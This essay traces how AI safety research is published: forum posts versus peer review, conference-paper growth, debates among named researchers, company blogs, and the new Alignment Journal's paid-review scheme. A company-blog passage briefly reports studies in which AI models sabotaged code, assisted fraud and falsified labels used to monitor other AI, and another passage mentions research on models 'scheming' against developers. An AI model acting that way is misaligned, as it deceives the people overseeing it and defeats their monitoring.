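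Formal writing had grown too. The Singularity Institute had produced a handful of formal works in its first decade. In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built a database of safety research. They tried to include every traditionally formatted work the main safety organisations had produced since 2016, and found about 360, or roughly 70 a year.

A later count covers only peer-reviewed papers. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. The table shows some of the years, and the 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

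| Year | Accepted papers | On AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The model read only titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is blurry, but no plausible error would account for a rise this steep. Most of the rise came from newcomers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had one, or about 16%. The older community was therefore publishing about thirty times as many conference papers as in 2019, while its share of the subject shrank.

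Some topics saw little of this growth. Across all the years, 657 of the 2,328 safety papers were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of reasoning and choice that MIRI had specialised in. Researchers who could run experiments on existing models found a venue receptive to their work, whatever they thought of academia, while theorists mostly stayed on the forum, where their work had readers.

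### Krueger, Manheim and the value to other people

Krueger's *Publish or perish* appeared in 2023, when that growth was just starting. He thought that safety researchers outside universities were missing the chance to reach people with useful expertise whom they didn't already know. He proposed that funders make their money conditional on work that outsiders could read and assess. He also suggested, cynically, that a group that doesn't write up its research properly has a "moat", because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to the group, and a more skilled competitor is less likely to appear and make it obsolete. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of planning this.

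Readers doubted that there was a moat. One pointed out that anyone can read the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that leaving ideas on a forum made them easier to steal, because academics give little credit for blog posts.

The more important disagreement was over whether peer-reviewed publication was worth the effort. A researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it said the decision wasn't close. He thought that getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the amount of research some people did. David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, answered that this was the wrong calculation because publication is a public good. Most of its benefits go to other people, so researchers who consider only their own gain will publish too little.

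Manheim's point changes the inequality. Write S for the extra value that everybody else gets from a paper compared with a forum post. An author has a private reason to submit when pB − C > A, but the field as a whole gains when

pB − C + S > A

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pB is 4, C is 5 and A is 2. The left side of the author's inequality is −1, which is less than A, so posting on the forum serves the author's own interests. Whether it is also the better choice for everyone depends on S, the amount outsiders gain when an idea appears in a paper. If S is 5, the left side of the second inequality is 4, and the field would have been better off with the paper. If S is 1, the left side is 0, and the forum post was the better choice for everyone.

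The evidence in the thread was mixed. One academic had shown forum posts to people in machine learning, who replied that they had never heard of the author and couldn't judge work with so little connection to code and mathematics. A reader who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning research often found the posts harder to follow than papers. But the researcher who had published no papers on alignment worked partly on neuroscience, and he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal articles. He contacted them directly, sometimes after reading one of their papers closely, and was told he might be the first person other than collaborators and referees to have read it that closely.

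That is a good argument against assuming that a published paper has readers. But Manheim thought the man was unusually active in approaching people, and noted that he had a PhD, which makes strangers more willing to answer. Manheim recommended starting with preprints, which bring much of the benefit without the wait. Some commenters understood that arXiv's moderators didn't want forum posts as preprints, while others pointed to posts that had been accepted after a thorough rewrite, and a few after a light one.

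### Can votes replace referees?

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at FHI, made a stronger case in an essay addressed to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He had read the Sequences and mostly liked them, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. But he argued that votes and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't amount to peer review. Commenters often aren't experts, and they can't stop a post from appearing, so authors have less reason to take them seriously. If an argument in the comments is still unsettled after six replies, the post stays up and hardly anybody reads the argument.

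He offered these only as possible explanations. His main argument was that many communities have wanted a good way to find the truth together, that nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and that a small group should defer to such a wide consensus about how to run an institution. This assumes that institutions spread because they work, which *Inadequate Equilibria* disputes. Cohen answered that anyone hoping to do better than peer review should study the alternatives with the rigour of a good economist before relying on them. The demand is reasonable, though few disciplines studied the alternatives that carefully before adopting peer review.

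Cohen was more persuasive on what referees will accept. He had published a peer-reviewed paper arguing that, under certain conditions, sufficiently advanced AI trained by reward would very likely kill everyone, although safety researchers often said that ordinary reviewers wouldn't understand them. He knew of no peer-reviewed argument that AI trained to imitate humans would do the same, and he suspected that the community believed this without ever demanding a proper argument for it.

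Cohen also described how one of his own results was received. He had published a proof at a leading theory conference that a certain kind of agent, if one of its settings is high enough, will do at least as well as a human without aiming to kill everyone. The forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment. Under his essay, a reader who liked his work commented that the theorem rested on strong assumptions, including a human mentor with access to the truth about the world. Cohen answered that the proof assumed nothing about the mentor, who could be a two-year-old. The reader added a note that Cohen disputed the point, but otherwise stood by the criticism. That comment became the most upvoted on the page.

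Cohen took the votes as support for his view, which they were if he was right about the theorem. A referee could have made the same mistake, but an editor would then have had to decide whether the author's answer dealt with it, and nobody on the forum had that job. However, the exchange was public, so any reader with enough mathematics could check the proof and see who was right, whereas referees' mistakes usually stay in an editor's files. This openness is the best part of Vance's 2012 case for forums, and a stronger argument than speed, since a preprint is just as fast.

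Cohen acknowledged the objection that AI risk would never have become a subject if everyone had waited for journals. He said researchers should investigate strange ideas that would matter a great deal if true, but governments should not accept them until somebody has defended them in peer review. By that rule, the early forum writing on AI was worth having, but it was a mistake to leave so much of it on forums.

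Tyler Cowen, an economist and well-known blogger, made a related demand in 2023. He asked the people who warned of catastrophe for published models of how it would come about, which economists in particular know how to produce. A model makes its assumptions visible, as Chalmers's three premises had done in 2010, though it can't show whether they are true.

### Seven desk rejections

Jakub Growiec, a professor who works on the theory of economic growth, had great trouble publishing "The Economics of p(doom)", which he wrote with Klaus Prettner. The paper sets out scenarios of existential risk and growth, and its title uses a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Growiec (2025) recounts in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* that audiences at several conferences and seminars received the paper well, but seven journals in a row desk-rejected it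 before one finally sent it to referees. *Futures*, which describes its subject as the interdisciplinary study of the future, replied that the results might be interesting but that the topic was outside its scope.

The *Futures* decision is hard to defend on the reason given. How surprising the whole run is depends on how selective the journals were. If each one desk-rejects a fraction d of everything it receives, and they decide independently, the chance of seven in a row is d^7. For d = 0.5 and d = 0.8 this gives

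0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

0.8^7 ≈ 21%

Seven rejections would strongly suggest a problem with this paper or its subject if the journals rejected half of all submissions without sending them to referees. If they rejected four-fifths that way, about one paper in five would be turned down seven times in a row. The rejections also gave Growiec a reason to write about the paper, while economists whose papers on AI were accepted at the second attempt don't usually post about it. Seminar audiences choose to attend, and they can enjoy a talk on a subject that an editor doesn't think belongs in the journal.

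This is one man's account of one paper, so it can't show that economics journals refuse the subject in general, but it does show that being a professor doesn't guarantee even a referee's report. Distrust wasn't the cause, since Growiec kept asking for peer review.

He complained on LessWrong that journals had repeatedly rejected his work, which makes the lack of similar complaints from the institute's first decade, the 2000s, a little more telling.

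### Company websites and a closed circle

By the mid-2020s, much of the best-funded safety research came from the companies that build the most powerful AI, and they often published it themselves. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carried several studies, including one that described AI models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI. These researchers have training and money, and their results attract readers as soon as they appear. For them, A is very high and a journal can add little to B, which is enough to explain where they publish without assuming a grudge against academia.

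Companies do review research before posting it on their blogs, but the reviewers may be looking for the wrong things. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers closely before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The employee said people took this into account when choosing projects. Another source there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are the recollections of people who have left, and in the Anthropic study a company did publish unwelcome findings about AI models. Readers still can't see what a company decided not to publish, and peer review wouldn't reveal it either.

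Outside the companies, Transformer found a field in which researchers, funders and employers were often friends, housemates or partners, many of them in and around San Francisco. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which, if anything, makes the criticism more credible. An independent researcher who had been hiring said the circle was attractive because he didn't have to vet people he already knew.

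Specialists in language processing complained to the magazine about newcomers to interpretability who ignored academic venues and so kept rediscovering existing methods. A reviewer had found the same fault in a MIRI paper in 2016. Another group of researchers compared studies of AI "scheming" (a model secretly working against its developers) to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. They thought a small, overlapping set of authors who shared the same worry could easily read too much into what the models did.

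Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that somebody who expects AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Such urgency can keep even well-trained, well-funded researchers from writing papers.

### Reviewing the forum's own posts

Some people in the field had wanted better checking for years. In LessWrong's annual review, users write assessments of older posts and vote on them. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts for the review of posts from 2021, and the organisers asked alignment researchers to treat it as a trial run for a review process of their own.

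Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, didn't expect it to work. He thought reviewers would repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, when it was more useful to go through the details. He also doubted that typical commenters knew enough machine learning to judge a technical paper's details. This was close to Cohen's complaint, though Shah used the forum a great deal. Shah already gave authors feedback in private, and he guessed that doing it in public would take ten times the work because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds.

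One participant in the discussion said that alignment researchers stayed away from existing venues because a decision within four months counted as fast, few reviewers knew the subject, many reviews were careless, and the researchers had often never learned to write a conference paper. He proposed a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return the first reviews within two weeks. Another participant said that people had suggested journals before but had always been too busy to start one.

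A series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment, called ILIAD, then tried out parts of the idea. For the proceedings of its 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They offered one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, a paper cost

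2.5 × 300 + 100 = $850

They had feared that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the summaries, but hardly any did. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies, perhaps because their payment didn't depend on it. The conference deadline may explain the promptness just as well as the payment does.

### The Alignment Journal

In early 2026 Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, announced a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal. Like the rationalists, they worried about traditional journals, which they considered slow and conservative, with editors who often didn't know the alignment literature. They thought machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term performance. They had also come to share Cohen's worry about forums. Work appeared there quickly, but unless it was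 among the most popular, it might never get a deep reading from an expert.

They intend to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 a paper. In one version of the scheme, a review earns $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if it is excellent, with $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn

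2 × (100 + 20 × 20) + 2 × 100 + 300 = $1,500

The founders think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce and this would add only 1.5% to 6% to that cost. They also warn that payment might drive out reviewers who used to do the work out of goodwill, that editors might favour their friends, and that other academics might see the journal as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

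Each published paper will carry a "reviewer abstract" of up to about three paragraphs, telling readers what the paper does, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper. This is a sensible way to use work that is otherwise mostly wasted, since a referee may spend days on a manuscript and most readers learn only that the journal accepted it. A reviewer abstract could also have helped the MIRI papers whose purpose readers couldn't see, because someone other than the author would have had to explain it.

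The plans are weaker on bias. Reviewers will know who wrote each paper, and the experiments at WSDM and with Vernon Smith's manuscript showed how much a famous name can help. The effect could be larger in a small field where many authors and reviewers know each other. The founders hope to offset this by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and they will let rejected authors publish the review discussion if they think it was unfair.

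By early September 2026 the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors and seven advisers. The editors included Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, and professors at MIT and Stanford. The advisers included Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal that year. People with this much standing could publish almost anywhere, so the journal isn't an outlet for outsiders whom other journals reject. A fund that pools donations for AI safety provided most of the journal's money for its first year.

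The journal's scope favours the theorists whom the conferences had passed over. A paper must make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, and the editors welcome proofs that something can't be done. They will decline essays that argue for a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. One reader suggested Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory" as an example of the philosophy that such a journal should publish. Growiec's paper would probably be excluded again, because the editors don't expect to review work on AI's effects on society for now.

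Another reader thought the first announcement seemed aimed more at LessWrong than at academics, with its talk of "key bets" and of making participation "credibly status-accruing". The organisers replied that this was just how they talked and that they would work on it.

The Alignment Journal is less conventional about AI. It lets authors and reviewers use language models freely, and where this does harm, it plans to change incentives rather than ban their use. The main exception is the editors' first look at new submissions, because these have not yet been filtered.

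The founders had expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They were inviting selected authors by early September and planned to admit everyone in October. They eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, compared with an average of about a year at the journals Björk and Solomon measured.
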